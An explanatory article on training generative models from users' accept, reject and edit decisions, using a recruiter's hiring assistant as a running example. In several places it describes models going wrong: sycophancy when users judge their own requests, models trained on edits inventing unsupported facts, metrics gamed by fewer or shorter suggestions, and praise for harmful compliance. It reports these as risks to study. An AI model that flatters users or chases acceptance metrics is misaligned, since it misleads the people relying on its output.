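# Training AI on each user's accept and reject decisions

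## How learning from accept and reject decisions works

Generative models produce text, images or code in response to a request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing material and then adjust them, often using people's judgements of which outputs are good. Users make such judgements without being asked whenever they keep or discard an output. Training on accept and reject decisions means recording those choices, using them to update the model, and repeating the process with the updated model, in the hope that its outputs move closer to what its users want.

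If a model can learn what a user is trying to achieve from little more than their accept and reject decisions, fairness criteria fixed in advance may be unnecessary. These criteria are conditions on how a system's outputs or errors may differ between groups, and they apply to every user. Dropping them is appealing because nobody would have to agree on a definition of fairness if each user could steer the model towards what they regard as right.

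A recruiter looking for a software engineer is a good test case for both questions. She gives an assistant the job description, and it drafts outreach messages and proposes shortlists of candidates. She sends some drafts and deletes others, keeps some names and archives the rest. LinkedIn launched a product like this, Hiring Assistant, in 2024. At the launch, a company executive said that recruiters' feedback on candidates would help it "continuously learn each recruiter's preferences", according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*. The executive gave no measurement to support this promise.

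Recruiters sometimes approve candidates without checking them closely, and a training record does not distinguish these approvals from careful ones. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who used generative AI to write job descriptions and scoring rubrics, screen applicants and summarise interviews. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but one said of the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved, "I can almost blindly move those 15%" on to an interview.

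### The loop

The procedure has four steps.

1. The model generates an output. The recruiter asks for a message to a candidate and the assistant writes one.
2. The recruiter accepts or rejects it. She sends the message, or she deletes it.
3. The software records her decision, along with the request and the exact draft.
4. The developer uses the accumulated decisions to change the system, which then generates again.

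Systems vary most in the fourth step. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion loop in which an editor plug-in reports whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, and training uses that report directly to update the model. A system can also change while its main model stays the same. In *Procedure Inference as Memory*, Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues at LinkedIn (2026) built a simulated hiring assistant in which the language model that infers a recruiter's priorities stays fixed. The changes are in the material the model reads, which is a log of that recruiter's past activity and, in some versions, a written procedure for interpreting the log.

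Repeating the process matters because a user can only judge the messages she sees. If the assistant only writes five-paragraph messages, she never gets the chance to accept a two-line one, however many decisions she makes. Each round has to show her some variety so that the next can build on what she liked.

### Policy, reward and fine-tuning

*Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), describes a language model as a probability distribution $P(y \mid x)$. For a request $x$, the model gives every possible output $y$ some probability, and the software then picks an output, often by drawing at random. The same request can therefore produce a short, plain draft one time and a long, formal one the next. The model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, is called a "policy".

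Training gives each output a number, called the reward, and tries to raise the average. In the simplest scheme, an accepted output gets 1 and a rejected output gets 0, so the average reward is the acceptance rate, the share of shown outputs that users accept. Suppose the assistant writes short drafts 40% of the time and long ones 60% of the time, and the recruiter accepts 80% of the short drafts and 30% of the long ones. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. If training shifts the mix to 90% short and 10% long, the average rises to 0.75. The model still writes the same two kinds of draft, but in different proportions, and nobody has told it what makes a good message.

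Fine-tuning, the usual way to shift a model's probabilities, means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific body of data. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that use rewards. The model produces outputs, each output gets a reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less so.

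### One output or two

The best-known way to train on human judgements is rather different from the recruiter's loop. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, such as the score in a game. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, assumed no such score was available and had a person judge which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3.

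This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then collect pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outputs to the same request is better, and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the reward. Finally they fine-tune the policy to score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The link between comparisons and rewards is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

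$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reward gap of about 1.4 gives the higher-reward output an 80% chance. Training the reward model means finding rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Accept-or-reject decisions are simpler to model because the reward model only predicts the chance that the user accepts a single output.

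People sometimes find it easier to compare options than to judge one by itself, an observation that Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, traces to psychological work of the 1920s. But comparison data is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes professional workforces that produce it under contract, and puts a smaller contract at roughly $500,000. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that yes-or-no labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Its training method needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output, and it matched or beat a leading pairwise method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

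That result is encouraging for the format, but it shows less than it may seem to. In the main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing pairs of outputs into one desirable and one undesirable example each, so the labels came from people who had seen both outputs. A recruiter clearing her queue sees only one draft and is also thinking about other things.

The user also differs from a paid annotator in that she wrote the request herself and has a stake in the answer. This is mostly an advantage, because she knows what she needs. But Lambert mentions that it is an open question in the field whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might guard against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The accept-or-reject loop gives both roles to the user by design.

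### What a yes or no leaves out

When the recruiter deletes a draft, the record contains the same "reject" whether she disliked the tone, spotted a wrong salary, or had heard that morning that the candidate had taken another job. The record also omits how strongly she objected, so a message she would have been ashamed to send counts exactly as much as one she nearly sent. Training can make the deleted draft less probable, which makes other drafts more probable, but the rejection contains no information about which of them would have been better.

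A comparison supplies some of this information because it shows which of two outputs is better. But as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Single decisions have an advantage here, because a recruiter can reject two bad drafts in a row, while an annotator who must choose between them has to mark one as better. Comparisons also don't always preserve how strong a preference is. Some early RLHF projects had annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer they preferred before training the reward model.

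Users could write down their reasons. Fernandes and colleagues describe feedback in ordinary language that identifies specific faults or suggests revisions. Such feedback carries detail that scores and rankings cannot, but writing it takes time, which the assistant is meant to save.

The alternative is to infer the reasons from many decisions together. In the simulation by Bodigutla and colleagues, each recruiter has five requirements (workplace type, location, skills, seniority and visa sponsorship). Each requirement has a hidden priority, high or low, and the simulated recruiter archives any candidate who fails a high-priority one. If she archives someone who fails on both location and seniority, either could be the reason. If she then accepts someone who fails on location alone, location was probably not the reason.

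Bodigutla and colleagues tested whether an assistant could name the requirement that a simulated recruiter had relaxed after candidates turned down her outreach. They gave each method ten cases in which the record contained enough evidence for an answer and ten in which it did not, where the right response was to abstain. Given the entire conversation history, the assistant named the right requirement in two of the first ten cases and correctly abstained in one of the second ten. The most balanced method, which retrieved selected events and interpreted them with the help of a procedure learned by reinforcement learning, was right in six cases of each kind. The test was small and deliberately hard. But the simulated recruiters follow fixed rules, and real ones are likely to be harder to read because they get tired and change their minds for reasons outside the record.

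### Approval and goal

The recruiter's decisions record what she approves of. Her goal is to fill the post with someone who takes the job, does it well and stays. Her approval and that outcome often go together, but nothing in the loop guarantees it, so even a perfect account of what she accepts would not fully capture her goal.

In hiring, a recruiter's approval is not enough to make a match, because the candidate must also want the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, notes that an employer may prefer a candidate who will not accept, and therefore separates the probability that a candidate is qualified from the probability that the candidate wants the job. For example, a recruiter might approve one engineer with probability 0.9, but he answers only 5% of messages like hers. She might approve a second with probability 0.6, and he answers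 half. The probability that she approves the engineer and he replies is 0.045 for the first and 0.30 for the second. A model trained only on her approvals would still rank the first engineer higher.

There is some sign of this gap in practice. The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues kept using generative AI while reporting only marginal gains in efficiency, and some reported higher turnover among the people they hired. The interviews show that continued use is weak evidence of good results, although interviews with 22 people cannot establish that the tools caused the turnover.

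A user's approvals can come to match her goal more closely when she experiences the consequences of her decisions. In Bodigutla and colleagues' simulation, a recruiter whose outreach fails relaxes one of her requirements, and her later decisions reflect the change. Consequences for other people don't feed back into her decisions this way. A qualified engineer whom the assistant never shortlists can't accept or reject anything, and the recruiter may never learn that he exists. A model could therefore serve her goal very well and still treat candidates unfairly.

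### Pooled and per-user training

It also matters whose decisions the system learns from. Pooled training fits one model to everyone's decisions, while per-user training fits some part of the system, perhaps only a small one, to one person's decisions.

Standard RLHF pools feedback from all users. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, it therefore assumes that every user has the same chance of preferring one output to another. When users disagree, the reward model's predictions match the share of users who prefer each output. If 80 out of 100 recruiters always prefer short messages and 20 always prefer long ones, it estimates an 80% chance that any given recruiter prefers the short one. That estimate is off by 20 percentage points for each recruiter in the majority and by 80 for each in the minority. Li and colleagues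 prove that the error is always larger for the minority, and increasingly so as the majority grows.

Suppose the same 100 recruiters now accept or reject single drafts, and each accepts only the length she likes. An assistant that writes both lengths equally often has an acceptance rate of 50%. Pooled training teaches it to write short messages for everybody, which raises the overall rate to 80% but lowers it from 50% to 0% for the 20 recruiters who like long messages. The model treats all the recruiters the same, even though the rising overall rate on a dashboard makes it look as if it is learning their individual preferences. Per-user training could in principle reach 100%.

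Pooling decisions from many recruiters provides more training data than one recruiter can. Li and colleagues accept that uniform preferences may be a reasonable assumption where people largely agree, as on factual accuracy. A pooled model can also adapt to information in the request, such as samples of the recruiter's earlier messages. Still, much of the evidence from deployed products comes from pooled training. The code editor Cursor, for example, trains its autocomplete on accept and reject decisions from a service that handles over 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a single new default model for its users. A higher acceptance rate there is good evidence that such decisions can train a model, but showing whether the model fits any particular programmer better would take results for individual users, including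 those whose tastes differ from the majority's.

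## Choosing which user actions count as an accept or a reject

When a recruiter sends one draft and deletes the next, she has clearly accepted the first and rejected the second. Many of her other actions are harder to classify, such as rewriting half a message before sending it, asking for another version, or leaving a draft open while she goes to lunch. Before training can start, the developer has to write a rule that labels such actions as accepts or rejects. The model learns from those labels even when they don't match what she meant.

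Explicit signals are actions a user takes only to give an opinion, such as clicking a thumbs-up button. Implicit signals are actions a user takes for another reason, such as sending a message, from which the developer infers an opinion. Explicit signals are easier to interpret, but users give few of them.

### Buttons

The main advantage of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons is that users click them to judge the output, but few outputs get rated. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use inside their editor. The 372 programmers in the sample rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, because they had little reason to interrupt their work.

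The outputs people rate may also be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, notes that users may be more likely to rate a reply that was notably helpful or notably bad. Users can also give a thumbs-down for reasons other than the text, such as a slow response.

### Pressing a key, and time-outs

In a code editor, the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, usually Tab. Every suggestion shown therefore counts as an accept or a reject, with no extra work for her. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a study of GitHub's coding assistant during its free preview in 2022, reports that programmers accepted 27% of the completions they saw. The study matched usage records to 2,047 survey responses and found that acceptance rate was the usage measure that best predicted how productive programmers felt, although the correlation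 was only 0.24. It also concluded that programmers value suggestions more as a starting point than for being correct. Some accepts therefore mean that the programmer expects to fix the suggestion faster than she could type the code herself.

A missing key press is more ambiguous. In RLinf's code-completion loop, the plug-in counts pressing Tab as an acceptance. It records a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This time-out gives every suggestion a label, but the plug-in records the same rejection whether the programmer disliked the code, answered the phone, or liked the code and typed it out herself.

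Time-outs can also introduce systematic bias. Suppose programmers want 80% of both short and long suggestions. They read the short ones in time, but half of the long ones they want take more than ten seconds to check. The plug-in would record an acceptance rate of 80% for short suggestions and 40% for long ones, and training would push the model towards short code.

RLinf had too little real usage to test its rule on programmers, so its experiment used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the completions from 0 to 10. The trained model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9. This is evidence that the training software can raise a score, but it doesn't test the ten-second rule, because the scores weren't affected by hesitation or distraction, as a programmer's response could be.

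Even a correctly recorded acceptance rate can mislead. GitHub at first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep.

A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. For a Copilot feature that proposes the next edit, GitHub tracks how often suggestions appear, how often programmers accept them and how often they actively hide them. In the test of one release, the rate at which suggestions appeared fell by 18.8% and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If these are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00). They were interrupted less, which was GitHub's aim, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model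 had become much more useful.

### Keeping or deleting the output later

A user who accepts an output may regret it a minute later. The Copilot study therefore checked whether accepted completions were still in the code after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, untouched or with limited changes. The equivalent check for the recruiter would be whether a candidate is still on her shortlist a week later.

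Persistence filters out hasty acceptances, but it covers only outputs that the user accepted, so it adds nothing about the 73% of Copilot suggestions that users didn't accept. Users may also delete an output for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a candidate withdrawing or a programmer dropping the whole feature. Waiting longer before checking makes this problem worse, because the output gradually becomes part of the user's own work and later changes have less to do with the model. All the persistence measures predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance rate did, and those with longer waits generally did worse than those with shorter ones. That is a reason not to rely on persistence alone, although perceived productivity is an imperfect measure of code quality.

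### Editing, and coactive learning

An edited draft falls somewhere between an accept and a reject, depending on how much the recruiter changes. She might change one word before sending the message, or keep only the candidate's name. A developer can set a limit on the amount of editing and count drafts under it as accepts and the rest as rejects. But that discards the text she preferred, which is the most informative part of the record.

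In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can use the same edit to train a model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the draft, or to reduce the amount of editing. They prove that the strengths of each method depend on the user, the data and the model. Imitation, for example, can work badly when users only partly improve a draft. In tests with simulated users, the best results came from training a model with each method, then choosing among the models based on how much editing their drafts needed.

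Coactive learning treats a user's edit as a comparison between the draft and the edited text. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, assume only that the edited text is better than the draft. A busy recruiter might correct a wrong salary and leave a clumsy opening sentence alone. Training the model to imitate her edited message would also teach it the clumsy opening. Comparing her message with the draft gives credit only for the corrected salary, because the opening is the same in both.

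The theory needs a measure of how much an edit helps. Let $R$ be the reward that a text has for the user, $y$ the draft, $\bar{y}$ her edited version and $y^*$ the best possible text. The edit has quality $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$R(\bar{y}) - R(y) \ge \alpha\,\big(R(y^*) - R(y)\big)$$

If the draft is worth 4 to her, her edited version 5.5 and the best message 10, her edit has closed a quarter of the gap between the draft and the best message, so $\alpha$ is 0.25. Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the model's outputs fall short of the best ones on average. Other things equal, halving $\alpha$ doubles that limit, so lazy edits slow learning but don't prevent it. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\alpha$.

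They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing positive film reviews, with models of 7 billion, 13 billion and 124 million parameters. A second language model, already trained for each task, simulated the user in place of a person. It either supplied a text slightly better than the draft or rewrote the draft's last few tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model's reward rose even when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary.

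Tucker and colleagues also trained models on the simulated user's pairwise comparisons of those models' own outputs. GPT-4 rated summaries from the model trained on edits better than the untrained model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained on comparisons. On the assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. An edit can be more informative than a comparison because the user adds text that the model might never have produced.

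The method also tolerated many random errors, which matters because users sometimes make a text worse. On the assistant task, the share of edits that lowered the reward rose above 45% late in training, but the final model did about as well as the one trained without such errors. However, these errors came from a simulated user with one fixed idea of quality, and real users can be consistently wrong. Coactive learning alone would also ignore every draft the recruiter sends unedited, because it provides no comparison.

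Even when an edit improves the draft, training on it can teach the model the wrong thing. For example, the recruiter might add "It was good to meet you in Lisbon" to a message. This improves the message, but nothing in the assistant's input mentioned Lisbon, so a model trained on many such edits learns to invent meetings.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found this problem in medicine, where doctors correct notes a model drafted from their conversations with patients. They estimate from 30,000 patient visits that over 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. They then built a public test set of hospital summaries with simulated edits and trained three models to imitate the edited versions. The models' summaries matched clinicians' own better but contained more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy score fell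 from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely solved this. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, the original model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine. The test is small, but its results match the automatic measures.

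Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one clinician's personal style. A developer who wants to fit a model to one recruiter should keep such edits, since they show how she differs from other users. But it is hard to sort edits automatically. The language model that labelled them as personal or general agreed with experts in only 13 of 25 cases.

### Asking again

A user who replies "shorter, please" is probably unhappy with the last output, and has also said why. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of programmers' follow-up messages. The model found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the feedback buttons had collected. Two of the researchers labelled 150 sampled messages by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs about 75% of the time.

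Messages that look like rejections can also have other causes. Pasted error logs looked like complaints until Nam and colleagues separated them from the programmer's own words, and a stressed programmer may be curt about a good answer. Asking again can also mean that the first answer was worth refining. About 7% of turns were negative and only 1% were positive, partly because people need to write back when something is wrong but can move on when it is right. A developer who used only these reactions would have about seven rejections for every acceptance.

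Researchers disagree about how useful such messages are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two large collections of conversations to test whether the content of users' complaints could improve a model. It helped on short benchmark questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure improvement. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, including on constructed cases where the right correction was known. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, yet language models acting as judges often preferred the worse revision. If they are right, some of the disappointing results reflect poor judging. However, their experiment concerns revising an answer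 the user has just criticised, which is easier than learning from the criticism to write better answers to other requests.

### Saying nothing, and interaction-grounded learning

Users most often give no response at all. In chat, this silence can mean that the user left to use a good answer or gave up after a bad one. A developer can either leave these cases unlabelled and lose most of the data, or guess what the silence means.

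The same action can also mean different things from different people. One recruiter copies a draft into her email program because she likes it, while another copies drafts into a document to rewrite them. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of Lassie the dog, who wags her tail when she is excited about her dinner, and Garfield the cat, who wags his when he is outraged at being served kibble.

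Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer what each user's actions mean. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) assumes that a user likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each output, and that she is indifferent to more than half of the outputs when the system chooses them at random. It also assumes that she expresses each attitude in the same way whatever the output is.

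The method looks for reactions that depend strongly on what the system showed. Suppose the assistant writes in ten styles and uses each for 10% of drafts. When a recruiter scrolls past a draft, each style is still about equally likely, so scrolling past reveals little. But when she copies a draft, there is a 60% chance that it was in the two-line style. In general, the algorithm infers that a user $u$ who reacts to an output $d$ with signal $s$ likes or dislikes it if

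$$P(d \mid s, u) > 2\,P(d \mid u)$$

The factor of two comes from assuming that she is indifferent to more than half of all drafts. Learning that she was indifferent can then at most double the probability of any particular draft, so a larger increase must mean that she cares one way or the other.

The algorithm needs at least one definitely negative signal, such as a "dislike" button, to tell liking from disliking, even if users press it only occasionally. Maghakian and colleagues added this signal after an earlier version, which classed users only as satisfied or unsatisfied, sometimes optimised for plainly negative reactions. That version treated dislikes as successes because both are rare.

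They tested both versions on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The two-state version increased dislikes by about 34% compared with the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. The three-state version performed about as well as the existing system without hand-tuning. In a separate simulation based on Facebook news posts, the three-state version gave readers of five news outlets similarly good recommendations, while using comments as the reward increased dissatisfaction among readers of three of the five. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later gave the first algorithm for user-dependent signals whose average shortfall from the best policy is proven to shrink towards zero.

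These systems choose among existing items, but a writing assistant rarely produces the same text twice. The developer would first have to group drafts, for instance by length and tone. The assumption that users react consistently is also doubtful for a recruiter who copies short drafts to send them and long ones to rewrite them.

### Selection bias

Even if every rating is accurate, the outputs that users rate can differ from those they leave unrated. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 700 are good. Recruiters rate 1% of the good drafts and 5% of the bad ones, which gives 7 approvals and 15 rejections. The approval rate among rated drafts is 7 out of 22, or 32%, although 70% of all the drafts are good. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because 100,000 drafts would give 700 approvals and 1,500 rejections, which is still 32%.

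If the developer knows how often users rate each kind of draft, they can correct the estimate by dividing each count by its rating rate. This gives 7 / 0.01 = 700 good drafts and 15 / 0.05 = 300 bad ones, which recovers the true 70%. The estimate depends only on the ratio between the two rates, but an error in that ratio can change it a lot. A developer who believed that users were three times as likely to rate a bad draft as a good one, instead of five, would get 58%. One who believed they were ten times as likely would get 82%.

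Developers seldom know this ratio, because they would need to know how many of the unrated drafts were good, and the ratings don't show that. Users would have given the same 7 approvals and 15 rejections if only 350 drafts were good and they had rated 2% of the good ones and 2.3% of the bad ones.

The distortion can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report a deployed system with an apparent quality of 34% and a corrected quality of an estimated 83%. They tested several corrections on public data, using GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which outputs users would rate. Methods that assumed little about how often users rate outputs missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points, while a method that started from a rough idea of those rates missed by 4 to 13 points.

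Developers can't directly estimate the ratio of rating rates from the ratio of rejections to approvals, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that it gives them a rough idea. In the recruiters' example, the ratio of rejections to approvals is 15 to 7, or about 2.1, while the ratio of rating rates is 5. Using the first ratio in place of the second always gives an estimated quality of exactly 50%, whatever the true quality, so the missing information has to come from a source other than these counts.

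A random sample is the most dependable source of accept and reject decisions. If the assistant picks 100 drafts at random and the recruiters judge all of them, the measured acceptance rate will usually be within about 9 percentage points of the true rate. Volunteered ratings are far less reliable, however many there are, because their bias is unknown.

Selection bias harms training as well as measurement when it varies between kinds of output. Suppose 70% of messages to engineers and 70% of messages to managers are good. Recruiters rate good and bad messages to engineers equally often, but are five times as likely to rate a bad message to a manager as a good one. The apparent approval rates are then 70% for engineers and 32% for managers. If a style appears in both groups but is more common in messages to managers, training will steer the model away from that style, even though the two groups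 of messages are equally good.

### A procedure for choosing and recording a signal

1. List everything a user can do after seeing an output, and write down at least one reason for each action that has nothing to do with the output's quality.
2. Choose as the main signal an action that the user has to take anyway. If the recruiter must send or delete every draft to clear her queue, nearly every draft gets a decision.
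3. Store what happened as well as the label: the request, the draft, the final text, the model version, whether the draft was on screen, and the time of each action. The developer can then change the rule later without collecting new data.
4. Keep "no decision" separate from "reject". If a time-out is necessary, set it by looking at how long users take over outputs that they do accept, separately for short and long ones.
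5. For edited outputs, keep both versions and mark any added facts that the model could not have known.
6. Ask for an explicit decision on a small random sample of outputs, and compare it with the label that the rule gave. Do this separately for different users and kinds of request, and change the rule where the two disagree consistently.

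## How reliable users' decisions are

A correctly recorded decision can still be a poor guide to what the user wants. The recruiter might reject a draft on Monday that she would have accepted on Thursday, or send one because she did not notice that its salary was wrong. It helps to ask separately whether she would decide the same way again (repeatability), whether other recruiters would decide as she did (agreement), and whether her decision matches an outside standard, such as the salary in the job description (accuracy).

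Users' decisions can be consistent, and other users can agree with them, even when the decisions are wrong. For example, a recruiter who is too hurried to check salaries will approve the same draft with the wrong salary every time, and equally hurried colleagues will approve it too.

### Deciding the same way twice

Few recent studies have asked people to judge the same model output twice. The closest to the recruiter's situation is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

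A simple model converts these figures into error rates. Suppose a person has a settled preference, and each decision departs from it with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two decisions match if both are right or both are wrong, so the share that match is

$$s = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2s - 1}}{2}$$

A repeat rate of 68% implies an error rate of one decision in five (0.2). The error rate is about 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. These estimates are rough. With 75 comparisons, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.31. The study also counted a second answer of "about the same" as a mismatch, which makes people look somewhat less consistent than they were.

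People are more consistent when the question depends less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, although that is a lenient test on such a short scale.

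In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, where the same person had happened to rate two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

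They then classified 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to an opinion formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer to a question about a celebrity can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These cases illustrate instability but can't show how common it is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their differing scores.

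The recruiter has more at stake than a paid annotator, so she may be more consistent. But she must also decide on drafts she has no opinion on, and a model trained on those decisions will learn preferences she doesn't have.

### Agreement between people

Agreement between people is much better documented. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), labellers in one instruction-following project agreed about 73% of the time, even though the developers selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

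Some disagreement comes from near-ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. The recruiter can't call a tie, because she must either send a draft or delete it, so some of her decisions will be close to random.

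*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, such as slips of attention and unclear instructions, and signal, which arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined were signal, with over 75% involving matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

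Such differences count as error when the developer pools users' decisions, but not when it trains on each user's decisions separately. If a recruiter consistently prefers long messages, per-user training should teach the model that preference, while in pooled training it adds scatter around the average. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens pooled training to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences.

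How often two users agree doesn't show whether their disagreements come from random error or different tastes. Suppose two recruiters agree on 68% of drafts. They might have identical tastes and each make random errors 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might make no errors and disagree about 32% of drafts because their tastes differ. Combining their decisions would help in the first case but hide their differences in the second. Having each recruiter judge the same drafts twice would distinguish the two cases, because she would match her own earlier decisions 68% of the time in the first and 100% in the second.

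A pooled reward model can also hide the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. A developer therefore can't count on such a model to show which users it fits badly.

### Yes-or-no feedback checked against known answers

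To measure how accurate users' decisions are, researchers need tasks with known answers. In *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback* (2022), Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues showed online workers texts that a weak model had categorized and asked whether each category was right. The workers' feedback was wrong 27% of the time for the sentiment of film reviews and 34% of the time for news posts in 20 categories, some of which overlap.

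Sharma and colleagues described each worker by the probability $\gamma$ of accepting a correct output and the probability $\delta$ of rejecting an incorrect one. Many workers scored high on both. But some accepted almost everything, so their $\gamma$ was near 1 and their $\delta$ near 0, while others rejected almost everything.

A user's overall error rate can be low even when their decisions are useless for training. If 90% of the assistant's drafts are good, a recruiter who sends every draft is wrong only 10% of the time, but her decisions don't distinguish good drafts from bad ones.

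### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Ordinary chat has no answer key, and even finding the feedback is difficult. Liu and colleagues used two collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors test anonymous models against each other. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, so it is closer to everyday use.

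Liu and colleagues labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations by hand as praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with or without a correction, a request for clarification, or no feedback. The labellers' agreement on whether a message contained any feedback was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, do the labelling. On whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

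Estimates of how often users give feedback also vary widely. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of the later messages in conversations. *WildReward* (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The samples differ, and the definitions may too, since Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as negative feedback.

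Praise was an especially doubtful signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with harmful requests. *WildReward* describes the reverse problem, in which users complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive question. In both cases the user's reaction is sincere but a poor guide to whether the model should repeat what it did.

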